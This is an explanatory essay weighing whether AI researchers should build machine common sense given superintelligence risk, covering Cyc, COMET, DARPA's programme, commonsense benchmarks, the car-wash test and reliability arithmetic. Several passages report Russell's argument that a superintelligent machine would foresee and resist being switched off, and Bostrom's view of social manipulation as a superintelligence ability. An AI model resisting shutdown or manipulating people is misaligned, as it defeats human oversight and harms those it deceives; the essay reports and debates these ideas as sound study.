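# Should Researchers Build Common Sense into Machines, Given the Risk of Superintelligence?

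## What machine common sense is and why building it might be dangerous

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense is the everyday understanding of objects, people and situations that lets a person or a machine cope with events nobody planned for. Suppose a guest at a party asks a robot waiter for a glass of wine, and the glass the robot picks up has a dead cockroach at the bottom. A human waiter would put that glass aside and find another. A robot programmed only to fetch, pour and serve would fill it and hand it over. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, give this example and that of a cleaning robot that meets a cat, which it should not run over, sweep up or put away on a shelf. Each rule is obvious once stated, but such rules are endless, so no designer can write them all down beforehand.

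Researchers have tried to give machines common sense since the 1950s, chiefly to make them more useful and less likely to fail. People who worry about advanced AI may conclude that this work should wait. If common sense is what machines lack, supplying it may bring closer a machine that outperforms people at almost everything, and no one yet knows how to make such a machine safe. The opposing view is that the danger comes from machines without common sense.

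### Knowledge, reasoning and the wish for both

Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about the everyday world that nearly everyone knows, such as that dropped cups fall, that the dead stay dead, and that nobody can pick up something out of reach. People seldom write these facts down because they assume every reader already knows them. Commonsense reasoning means drawing sensible conclusions about ordinary situations from incomplete information, and revising those conclusions when new facts arrive. *Can (Should) We Incorporate Common Sense Into AI/ML Solutions?* (Stankovic, 2026) gives the example of a system that knows about gravity and is told that someone has dropped an object. The system concludes that the object will fall quickly to the ground, but it has to revise that conclusion if the person is scuba diving or in space, or if the object is a feather and the day is windy.

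Much of this understanding concerns physical objects. A pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot and none in the pin. Another part concerns time and cause. If Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, then Mozart died first. If the number of foxes in a wood falls, fewer rabbits die, at least for a while. A third part concerns what other people believe and want. Davis and Marcus discuss the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer wakes to find his horse's severed head in his bed. To follow it, a viewer must see that the people who left the head wanted the producer to know who they were, and to realise from this that they could kill him too. Davis and Marcus judged in 2015 that reasoning about time was largely solved, while research on the everyday understanding of other minds had hardly begun.

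In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, the computer scientists Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as skill in applying what people learn from daily experience to ordinary, practical goals, which is different from just possessing facts. They compare many earlier programs to calculators for facts, in which a user enters some axioms, presses a button and reads off a conclusion that doesn't affect what the program does next. They suggest that people use common sense when something odd interrupts a routine. It offers a quick explanation or a next step, and slower analysis takes over if that fails. In a lecture summarised in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense*, Brachman added that common sense is broadly known, obvious and simple, and generally about mundane things.

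The ambition to give machines this ability is nearly as old as the field. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), presented at a symposium in 1958, proposed a program named the Advice Taker. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences, which state facts, as well as imperative sentences, which give orders. To change the program's behavior, someone would tell it a fact about the world, much as a head waiter might tell a new recruit that guests send back dirty glasses, and the program would work out the consequences for itself.

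Ten years later, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) generalised the point in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a program that acts intelligently in the world needs a general representation of the world to interpret its inputs. They wanted a program that would infer which strategy would achieve "its assigned goal". The goal came from outside the program, which matters a good deal to the dispute over safety.

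In the 1980s, researchers gained a practical reason to build common sense into machines, in addition to the theoretical one. Expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, gave bad answers or none when a case fell just outside their expertise. Researchers called this brittleness and hoped that everyday knowledge would fix it. That hope was one reason for Cyc, a long-running project to write such knowledge down.

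### Superintelligence, capability and alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A pocket calculator outperforms humans at arithmetic, and the program AlphaGo has beaten the world's best players at the board game Go, but neither is close to being a superintelligence because each exceeds humans in only one domain.

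The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under given conditions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers also use "alignment" for the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers, users and the wider society may want different things, so whose intentions should count is a further question.

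The robot waiter's capability includes recognising the cockroach and predicting that the guest will be disgusted. Its alignment determines whether it then puts the glass aside. A robot could have this capability but lack the alignment, and it would then serve the wine despite recognising the cockroach.

### The argument for restraint

Different writers supply the steps of the argument for restraint. Put together, they run as follows.

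1. Common sense is an ability that powerful general AI needs.
2. Supplying it brings superintelligence closer.
3. If developers build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, they risk catastrophe.
4. A researcher's work makes a real difference to when superintelligence arrives.
5. Therefore researchers should not do that work now.

Davis and Marcus offer the clearest support for premise 1. They argue that human-level performance in language, vision and robotics will require basic knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. He lists a real rather than superficial understanding of human language among the breakthroughs still needed for human-level AI.

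*Is AI Advancing Too Quickly?*, an article in the trade publication RTInsights, states premise 2 bluntly, claiming that once somebody builds a common-sense AI as intelligent as a human, one that is twice as smart will soon be within reach. This is an extrapolation, and people who want a mechanism for it usually point to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates as a result.

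The best-known case for premise 3 is Russell's own. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell wrote that AI research follows a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argued that because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, a sufficiently powerful machine will pursue the wrong thing very competently. Switching it off will not help, because a superintelligent machine will have foreseen the attempt. Even without a wish to live, it would have a reason to stay on, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future in January 2026, rates the danger higher still. It puts human extinction or complete disempowerment at possibly more likely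 than not, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

Premise 4 is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person does something and what would have happened otherwise. A favourite illustration, which Russell gives in the getAbstract interview, is that Ernest Rutherford declared on 11 September 1933 that nobody could extract energy from the atom, and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell uses the story to show that breakthroughs can come overnight. It only partly supports premise 4, because it doesn't show how soon another physicist would have had the same idea.

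The first four steps are factual claims and the fifth is a recommendation, so the argument also needs a judgement that the added risk outweighs the good the work would do in the meantime. The word "now" also limits the conclusion, so the argument is not an objection to building common sense into machines after researchers have solved alignment.

### The argument for building

The opposing argument starts from machines already in use. Its premises are lettered to distinguish them from the earlier ones.

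- (a) Companies put machines to work in places where unexpected things happen, and will go on doing so.
- (b) In such places a machine without common sense does harm.
- (c) Common sense is what would make a powerful machine safe: with it, the machine could recognise that something is wrong, respond sensibly, explain itself and take correction.
- (d) Therefore researchers should build it, and nobody should deploy an autonomous machine that lacks it.

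Brachman and Levesque are the chief advocates of building common sense into machines. In their 2021 paper, they write that no system presented as autonomous should go into use without it. Brachman repeats this in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, where he predicts that companies will deploy systems without common sense anyway and that "we'll probably see the consequences".

Examples of machines lacking common sense range from the absurd to the serious. The publisher's summary of Brachman and Levesque's *Machines like Us* describes a self-driving car at a traffic light that is stuck on red. The car can avoid obstacles, follow lanes and calculate routes, but none of these abilities helps it, whereas a human driver would soon understand the problem and find a way round. TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?* reports that the voice assistant Alexa suggested that a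 child touch a penny to the prongs of a plug in a live socket. In San Francisco in 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. According to TechTarget, the robotaxi failed to recognise that someone was still caught in its wheels.

Premise (c) goes well beyond these cases. A robotaxi would plausibly have done less harm if it had understood its surroundings better, but road accidents cannot establish that the same understanding would keep a superintelligence safe.

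### Where the critics disagree

The record of existing systems casts doubt on premise 1, that powerful AI needs common sense. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described these systems' abilities as "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer tasks. If machines can get this far with such patchy common sense, it may be less of a bottleneck than Davis and Marcus thought.

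Critics of premise 2 doubt either that anyone can supply general common sense or that doing so would lead to superintelligence. Stankovic doubts the first. What counts as common sense depends on culture, age, place, history, mood and other factors, and because these interact, the number of cases grows exponentially. He therefore postulates, without proof, that the general problem is intractable, and he expects approximations to bring progress within particular domains. He also considers whether researchers should build common sense at all, but he weighs its usefulness against the computing it requires and does not discuss superintelligence.

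Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, belongs to the second group. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people but have gained little from them. Two reviewers of Russell's book *Human Compatible* also had doubts. David Leslie was unconvinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, and Melanie Mitchell questioned whether a machine could surpass the generality of human intelligence and still keep a computer's speed and precision. If Mitchell is right, a machine with full common sense might be rather like a person.

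Premise 3, the risk of catastrophe, has drawn the most criticism. Russell's 2019 article lists several objections in order to answer them. Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, held that machines will not seek power or self-preservation unless people build such drives in. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attributed the fear to ignorance of what a new technology will do and complained that the pessimists forget the benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* goes further, arguing that advanced AI is more likely to reduce threats to humanity than to add to them, for instance by speeding up vaccine design.

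The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises the objection most closely related to common sense. He thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell answers that the program might fully understand those problems and give them no weight. His answer rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

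Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, objected to the "now" in the conclusion. He compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars".

One objection to premise 4 is that if one researcher stops, another will do the same work. The January 2026 essay is hard to reconcile with individual restraint for a related reason, since it proposes an international ban and describes all other measures as insufficient.

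Russell thinks the risks are more than minimal but can be overcome, and he wants to replace the standard model rather than halt the research. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes machines that would defer to people because they are uncertain about the true objective.

Stankovic doubts the argument for building common sense into machines. He thinks the real task is to prevent errors and nonsensical outputs, and he expects methods that make systems more robust to remove many of them, with common sense as a supplement. He also cites a study by Whiting and Watts in which agreement on what counts as common sense was in the 80% range for simple matters, such as facts about technology, but near 50% for matters involving human behaviour and social norms. A designer who wants a machine to follow common sense about people would first have to decide whose common sense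 to use.

Even the advocates qualify premise (c). Brachman told TechTarget that common sense "only takes you so far"; if it always worked, he said, subway stations would not need signs telling passengers not to climb down to the track for things they have dropped. Levesque added that it is not enough for a machine to know the right principles and be able to recite them; they have to guide what it does.

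## How machines gained common sense, and how much came from research aimed at it

Language models now answer everyday questions that no program of the 1980s and 1990s could answer. The argument for restraint depends partly on whether that ability came from research aimed at common sense or was a by-product of training larger general-purpose models. If it was a by-product, pausing commonsense research would have done less to hold it back.

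Some researchers wrote facts and rules by hand. Others collected everyday knowledge from the public or the Web and trained models on it. The developers of large language models mostly trained their systems to predict text instead, and the systems gained everyday knowledge as a by-product.

### Facts and rules written by hand

The largest attempt to write common sense down is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s and developed at his company, Cycorp. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Lenat described common sense as tens of millions of rules of thumb that people almost never state. His team wrote them in formal logic so that a program could derive new statements from them.

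The stuck traffic light in Brachman and Levesque's book *Machines like Us* gives an idea of how rule-based reasoning works. Suppose a program is driving to a shop on 4 July. The light has been red for five minutes, and a marching band is approaching. The program could reason roughly like this:

1. A stored rule holds that traffic lights normally change within a few minutes. This one has not, so something needs explaining.
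2. Other stored facts are that parades close streets, that parades have marching bands, and that American towns hold parades on 4 July.
3. The date and the music both fit, so the best explanation is that a parade has closed the street.
4. Nobody can drive across a closed street. The program looks for a route that avoids the parade and, if there is none, picks a similar shop elsewhere.

Without the band and the date, a broken light would be the more likely explanation, and the program would turn round and cross at the next junction. Anyone can check these steps afterwards, which Lenat considered a great advantage of formal systems.

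Cyc uses a much richer logic than this. Lenat found that simple links between pairs of things were not enough, because people easily follow beliefs about other people's wishes about still other people's expectations, five or more levels deep. Understanding the severed horse's head in *The Godfather* takes several such levels. Drawing conclusions from statements this complicated is slow, and Lenat said that over 35 years his team had found about 1,000 ways to speed it up.

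Cycorp found clients in military and medical work, but Cyc never became the general source of common sense that its makers had hoped for. David Gunning of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reviewed its record before the agency started its own programme. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, called the effort impressive but blamed its limits on the brittleness of symbolic logic, a problem that everyday knowledge was supposed to cure. Cyc's concepts are black and white and never quite match human ones, questions in ordinary English never quite match Cyc's concepts, and developers have to adapt the system for each application.

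The computer scientist Henry Kautz, who reviewed Brachman and Levesque's book, thinks the reasoning is as much of a problem as the concepts. Any surprising event has an unlimited number of explanations. If the band is playing but the light was also flickering a minute ago, the program needs another rule to choose between a parade and a fault. It needs such a rule for every pair of explanations in every set of circumstances. Kautz would replace these rules with probabilities. Yejin Choi, who led commonsense research at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that this would be enough. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022), she points out that somebody still has to supply a probabilistic system's variables and rules, and that nobody knows how to do that on the scale of everyday life.

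### Collected knowledge used to train models

Logicians were scarce, so Open Mind Common Sense and ConceptNet gathered everyday facts from the public over the Web. ConceptNet is a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled arrows join short phrases. For example, an arrow labelled "causes" might run from "napping" to "energy". Other projects used software to collect facts. A system called NELL began reading the Web around the clock in January 2010, and by 2018 it had 120 million beliefs, each with a level of confidence. Gunning thought such systems grew far more easily than Cyc but understood too little to do much beyond looking up answers.

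Choi's group instead used a graph to train a language model. The Allen Institute started its commonsense project, Mosaic, in 2018, according to Communications of the ACM's *Giving AI Common Sense*. The researchers built ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events with their usual causes, effects and motives, written in ordinary English. By 2022 it held more than 1.3 million facts and rules. To make a model called COMET, they took a neural language model that had already learned from a large body of text and trained it further on ATOMIC's entries.

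In Choi's example, a user enters "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches". COMET treats Gary as the person in the event and completes the kinds of statement it has learned from ATOMIC. It generates "to start a fire" for what Gary wants and "to get a lighter" for what he needed to do beforehand. ATOMIC has no entry about stacking kindling, so COMET must have generalised from other entries and from its earlier training on text.

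Choi counts both answers as correct. The first is impressive, but the second is a little odd, since a man with matches doesn't need a lighter. COMET seems to have produced something people generally need to light fires, regardless of what Gary already had. Much larger models make similar slips.

The design avoids two of Cyc's difficulties. It uses ordinary language, so nobody has to invent symbols for the situations it describes. COMET also writes its answer word by word instead of comparing every possible answer. Choi thinks people do much the same when they see a picture of one monster running behind another and immediately take it for a chase, without first considering and rejecting the idea that the monsters are running backwards.

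Later, in Symbolic Knowledge Distillation, Choi's colleagues had GPT-3, a general large language model from OpenAI, write a new version of ATOMIC. Choi reports that it surpassed the human-written version in scale, quality and diversity. GPT-3 already contained enough common sense to improve on a resource that people had built to supply it, though OpenAI had not designed the model for that purpose.

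### Everyday knowledge from predicting text

A large language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text and adjusting its internal numbers when it gets them wrong. This teaches common sense even though people rarely write down what everybody knows, because unstated facts still influence what they write. Few writers mention that dropped cups fall, but when a character drops one, the next sentence is quite likely to mention broken china. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned something about what happens when cups are dropped.

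Winograd schemas test this kind of learning. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern introduced them in 2012 as an improvement on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. A schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, and changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". "They" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". Grammar doesn't determine which group is meant, so the designers expected that a machine would have to reason about councils, protests and permits.

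A language model can get the answer without a stored rule about permits or an explicit deduction. A tester replaces the pronoun with each candidate and checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. In the text the model learned from, officials who refuse permits often worry about disorder, so "the councilmen feared violence" scores higher. If the verb is "advocated", "the demonstrators advocated violence" scores higher.

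The challenge's designers had tried to exclude sentences that word statistics alone could resolve, but models such as Google's BERT learned from so much text that they picked up the relevant associations anyway. Morgenstern told Communications of the ACM that the designers had believed the challenge would require commonsense reasoning, and added, "This is not the case." She granted that the statistics reflect some commonsense knowledge, though she thought real common sense would also connect ideas that are far apart in the text or that nobody has written down.

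The designers had sound reasons to reject their own test once machines passed it, though doing so can look like changing the standard. A pass was evidence of common sense only as long as there was no easier way to pass, and there turned out to be one. That makes a pass inconclusive, so it can't show that common sense is absent either. COMET's answer about Gary also suggests that statistical learning can handle some situations that are missing from the material researchers wrote to teach it.

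Some everyday reasoning is a poor fit for models that write from left to right. If a street was dry at midnight and is wet at dawn, working out what happened in between requires reasoning from both facts. Commonsense research by Choi and her colleagues produced a method for this, DeLorean, but it needs an existing general language model to work on. It leaves the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, unchanged. DeLorean drafts the missing middle, checks how well the known ending follows from it, and repeatedly revises the draft to fit both the past and the future. Choi reports that it did better than a range of other methods, including some trained for the task.

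### DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

DARPA tried to speed up the field. In an October 2018 concept paper, Gunning called the lack of common sense perhaps the most significant barrier between narrow AI applications and more general, human-like systems. Advocates of restraint could quote this to support the premise that powerful AI needs common sense.

The paper also lists benefits that would appeal to the other side. A commonsense service could check whether another AI system's actions were reasonable and safe, especially in unfamiliar situations. It could also help machines interpret sensor data and work with people, and it could make AI systems more generally capable by letting them master new fields without large amounts of special training. DARPA expected the same technology to provide both the safety check and the added capability.

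Gunning proposed two lines of work. One would build models that learn from experience as a child does, an early form of the learned world models that some researchers now favour. Developers would test them against what psychologists know about babies up to 18 months old. Babies expect objects to hold together, to move along continuous paths, and to start moving only when something touches them. They also come to expect that people have goals and that unsupported things fall. Babies show measurable surprise when an event breaks one of these expectations, and a model watching the same scene would have to produce a comparable signal. Harder tests would require the model to learn about a new object or solve a problem.

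The other line of work would build a system that learned by reading the Web, "like a research librarian", and could answer questions about what an average adult knows. To test such a system, Gunning pointed to benchmarks from the Allen Institute, with large sets of questions about physical objects, social situations and likely explanations.

Matt Turek, who ran the four-year programme, told Communications of the ACM that some participants in its question-answering work had met most of the goals for existing benchmarks after only about a year. He credited the rapid improvement of large language models and added, "That doesn't mean that they've learned common sense." He thought tasks in which a system has to produce its own answer were more informative than multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, though such tasks are harder to score in bulk.

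Turek's remark was about existing benchmarks, not the tests based on infants. But it does count against Gunning's suggestion that the most critical limitation might be the lack of concepts grounded in perception, such as the mental picture people use to judge whether an elephant fits through a doorway. Language models learned largely from text and still met most of the benchmark goals, so either grounding matters less than he suggested or the benchmarks did not test for it.

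### Whose common sense the tests measure

Benchmarks of this kind compare a machine's answer with one the designers marked as correct, which works only if people agree on the correct answer. Stankovic's figures on agreement come from *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024). Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 short claims, including proverbs, lines from political campaign emails and entries from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Each of 2,046 people rated 50 claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would.

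The researchers combined the two answers into a score. If p is the share of people who agree with a claim, then consensus is c = 2|p − ½|, which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Awareness, a, is the share who correctly predict the majority view. The claim's "commonsensicality" is √(c × a), so it is high only when both are high. For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that experience is imperative for running a country, a consensus of 73%, and 21 expected most people to agree, an awareness of 95%. The claim scored 83%.

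The study's participants rated claims, not the output of AI systems as Stankovic describes. Stankovic's figures of about 80% for technology and near 50% for social norms therefore concern disagreement among people rather than the quality of any machine's answers. Liu's slides on the study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)* (Liu, 2024), give a similar ranking, with technology, natural science and geography scoring high and philosophy, social science and religion scoring low. CSSLab, the authors' laboratory, reports on its project page, *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, that people judge others' views on technical topics almost perfectly but overestimate how many share religious beliefs.

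Shared beliefs become rarer as the list of claims grows. In an analysis of 50 claims, only about 8% of people gave matching responses on a quarter of them, and almost nobody did on half. No participant rated every claim, so the researchers estimated most of these responses with a statistical model, a method that Liu notes probably overstates agreement. Age, education and politics made little difference to a person's score. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that people with greater social perceptiveness, the ability to understand what others think, scored higher.

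Two years later the same researchers and a colleague gave the claims to 35 language models. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) reports that 25 of the models scored below the median person. The best, an open model called Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants. Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models of 2024, scored higher than only about a third.

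The study is better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models' common sense. A model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the majority, even a slim one. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up, but so did 9 of the 21 people who rated it, and few would say those nine lack common sense. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the supposedly correct labels. A machine with a near-perfect score on such a test has partly learned to agree with the test's designers. The problem is smallest for physical facts, on which people mostly agree. A robot waiter could do much of its work with those facts alone, but it would still need social knowledge to deal with the guests.

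### Walk or drive?

In early 2026, most of the leading models answered a simple question wrongly. A Mastodon user named Kevin posted that he had told four chatbots he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four said walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to Kevin's post. It also reports that commenters on the forum Hacker News connected the question with the frame problem. That problem, the difficulty of telling which unstated facts matter, goes back to McCarthy and Hayes in 1969.

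*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) describes a larger trial in which each model had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* (felix089) reports that 11 of the 53 correctly chose driving on a single run. When the tester asked each model ten times, only five of those 11 were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right. Wunderlich also put the question to 10,000 people, and only about 71.5% got it right, although he remarks that any human knows the answer instinctively. Some may have been careless or thought it was a joke, but the figure is a fairer standard for machines than a perfect score.

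One explanation for the error is that models give the short distance more weight than the purpose of the trip. In an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek both recommend walking and list reasons why driving such a short distance is inefficient. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this explanation on seven models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. Six favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average odds between about nine to one and about a million to one. The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving every time.

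The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. The car has to be at the car wash, so distance should not affect that answer. In all seven models it did, in much the same way as for the coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the odds towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so it influenced the answer alongside distance but did not determine it. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the right answer. Larger models were not reliably better.

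*The Model Says Walk* attributes the error to how models use a fact, and an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports this. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) used a prompt based on STAR, an interview technique in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result. With that prompt alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials, each time noting that the car had to be at the car wash. When the researchers put the same instructions inside the longer prompts of a working product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another. The model had the relevant knowledge, but whether it used that knowledge depended on the surrounding text. Brachman and Levesque's definition requires effective use of everyday knowledge, so this counts as a failure of common sense.

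The models named in these tests go up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer systems have since overtaken. The results describe early 2026 and do not show whether the newest models still answer "walk". A correct answer from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the question is now famous. In a poll by the company Opper, the model Sonar Pro chose driving and mentioned the car wash test in its explanation.

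Newer models have faced a harder everyday task, driving a car. In September 2026, a group of technology workers had language models steer a Toyota Corolla round a simple course in an empty car park. *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) reported that the models had no prior training data for the task. The four entrants were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and only GPT-6 Astra finished, according to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026). The car moved very slowly, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble. One finisher out of four is a modest result by the standards of Waymo's robotaxis, whose developers spent years training them to drive, but GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and finishing the course took some practical grasp of space and movement.

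These uneven results fit the "jagged" abilities that Bengio and colleagues described, so a model's failure on one easy question is weak evidence about what it can do on other tasks.

### How much came from dedicated research

Most of the breadth of common sense that machines have gained came from general scaling, meaning larger models trained on more text with more computing power. Decades of work on Cyc did not produce a generally useful service. Language models overcame Winograd schemas and met most of DARPA's benchmark goals within about a year, and GPT-3 wrote a better version of ATOMIC than people had. Nguyen and colleagues found that, within model families, commonsensicality was 8.6 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in size. Choi, who had spent years on the alternative, acknowledged in *Common Sense* (2023) that scale appeared to be "the winning recipe in today's leaderboards".

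Research aimed at common sense was also small in scale for most of this period. Choi recalls that until a few years before 2022, researchers avoided the word "commonsense" if they wanted the mainstream to take them seriously. We can't tell what this neglected specialty would have achieved with the same money by comparing it with the main effort of a rich industry.

Targeted training did make a large difference in some cases. Choi's colleagues trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Human checkers accepted between 80% and 92% of its answers, against 52.3% for GPT-3 without such training. Choi concluded that scale alone does not give a model human values. In her 2023 talk, she argued that smaller academic models can still outperform much larger ones if researchers supply them with knowledge or better methods of reasoning.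 Size does not fully explain the results of the later studies either. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, Flan-T5-XXL, an older and fairly small model, did about as well as a version of GPT-4.

Researchers working on common sense also created many of the tests used to measure progress, including Winograd schemas and the Allen Institute's benchmarks. These tests may have helped developers find and fix weaknesses in general models, even where the test designers contributed nothing to the training, but no one has measured this effect.

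The credit can't be divided exactly from the available evidence, but language models would probably have acquired most of their everyday knowledge even if every commonsense project had stopped in 2018. That weakens the claim that one researcher's restraint delays superintelligence. It is less clear that models would have learned, without such research, to use the facts they already have, which they failed to do on the car wash question. Larger models did not reliably do better on that question, and a short prompt written to address the failure raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a perfect score.

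## How common sense could bring superintelligence closer

Premise 2 of the argument for restraint, that supplying common sense brings superintelligence closer, needs a mechanism, and one possibility starts with reliability. A machine with common sense makes fewer absurd errors, so people can leave it to work alone for longer. It also copes better with unfamiliar settings and predicts more accurately what people will do. A machine with these abilities can do useful AI research, and the systems it helps to build do that research better still. If that last step does not happen, people get a more useful machine but no intelligence explosion.

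### Fewer errors, longer tasks

Small gains in reliability have large effects on long tasks. If a machine gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. For a 100-step task, that is about 37% when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% when each step succeeds 99.9% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
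|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A machine that makes a tenth as many errors can attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of finishing. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single questions, yet it could turn a machine that needs constant supervision into one that mostly doesn't.

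Common sense could help a machine notice and fix its mistakes, even if it makes them as often as before. A machine that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but fixes nine out of ten does as well as one that makes a mistake on one step in a thousand. Brachman and Levesque describe much the same role for common sense when a routine breaks down.

The formula treats mistakes as independent, but real mistakes cluster. GPT-5.2 answered the car wash question wrong on all ten attempts, so asking again would not have helped. Such a model may complete most long tasks but fail every time on a few kinds, and users cannot tell which kinds from its average success per step. Users who cannot predict these failures have to check everything the model does.

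Software agents have nevertheless advanced a long way with patchy common sense. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Epoch built a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. One likely reason is that software gives constant feedback. An agent can run its program, see it crash and try again, whereas a robot waiter cannot undo the mistake of serving the cockroach.

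The errors that remain look more like lapses of common sense. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Understanding what someone meant and seeing what matters in a situation are both central to common sense, so these failures support the claim that more common sense would let people hand over longer tasks to AI.

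### New settings and other people

A machine that needs special training for every job can take on new jobs only as fast as people can prepare that training. DARPA hoped that common sense would remove this limit. GPT-6 Astra's slow drive round a car park suggests that general-purpose models have begun to do new jobs without special training.

Wider use of a model can pay for a better one, though it does not in itself make the model more intelligent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output finances more computing power and data for the next models. Common sense would strengthen this loop by letting AI work in homes, in hospitals and on building sites, where surprises are frequent. This route is slow because the money must first be turned into chips, buildings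 and power stations, so people have time to see what is happening.

Predicting people matters in a different way, because everyday knowledge of other minds is part of social manipulation, an ability that makes a superintelligence frightening. Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "cognitive superpowers" of a superintelligence, along with strategy, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) pointed out that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, because anyone who comes across as completely amoral is at a great disadvantage in dealing with them.

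It is less clear that such knowledge speeds up AI research. A program that improves training methods deals mostly with code and measurements, and needs to understand people mainly to follow their instructions. The ability to predict people has more effect on how much harm a superintelligence could do than on how soon one arrives.

### Bostrom's model of runaway growth

The claim that AI research by AI could run away has a simple mathematical form. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that

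rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain takes.

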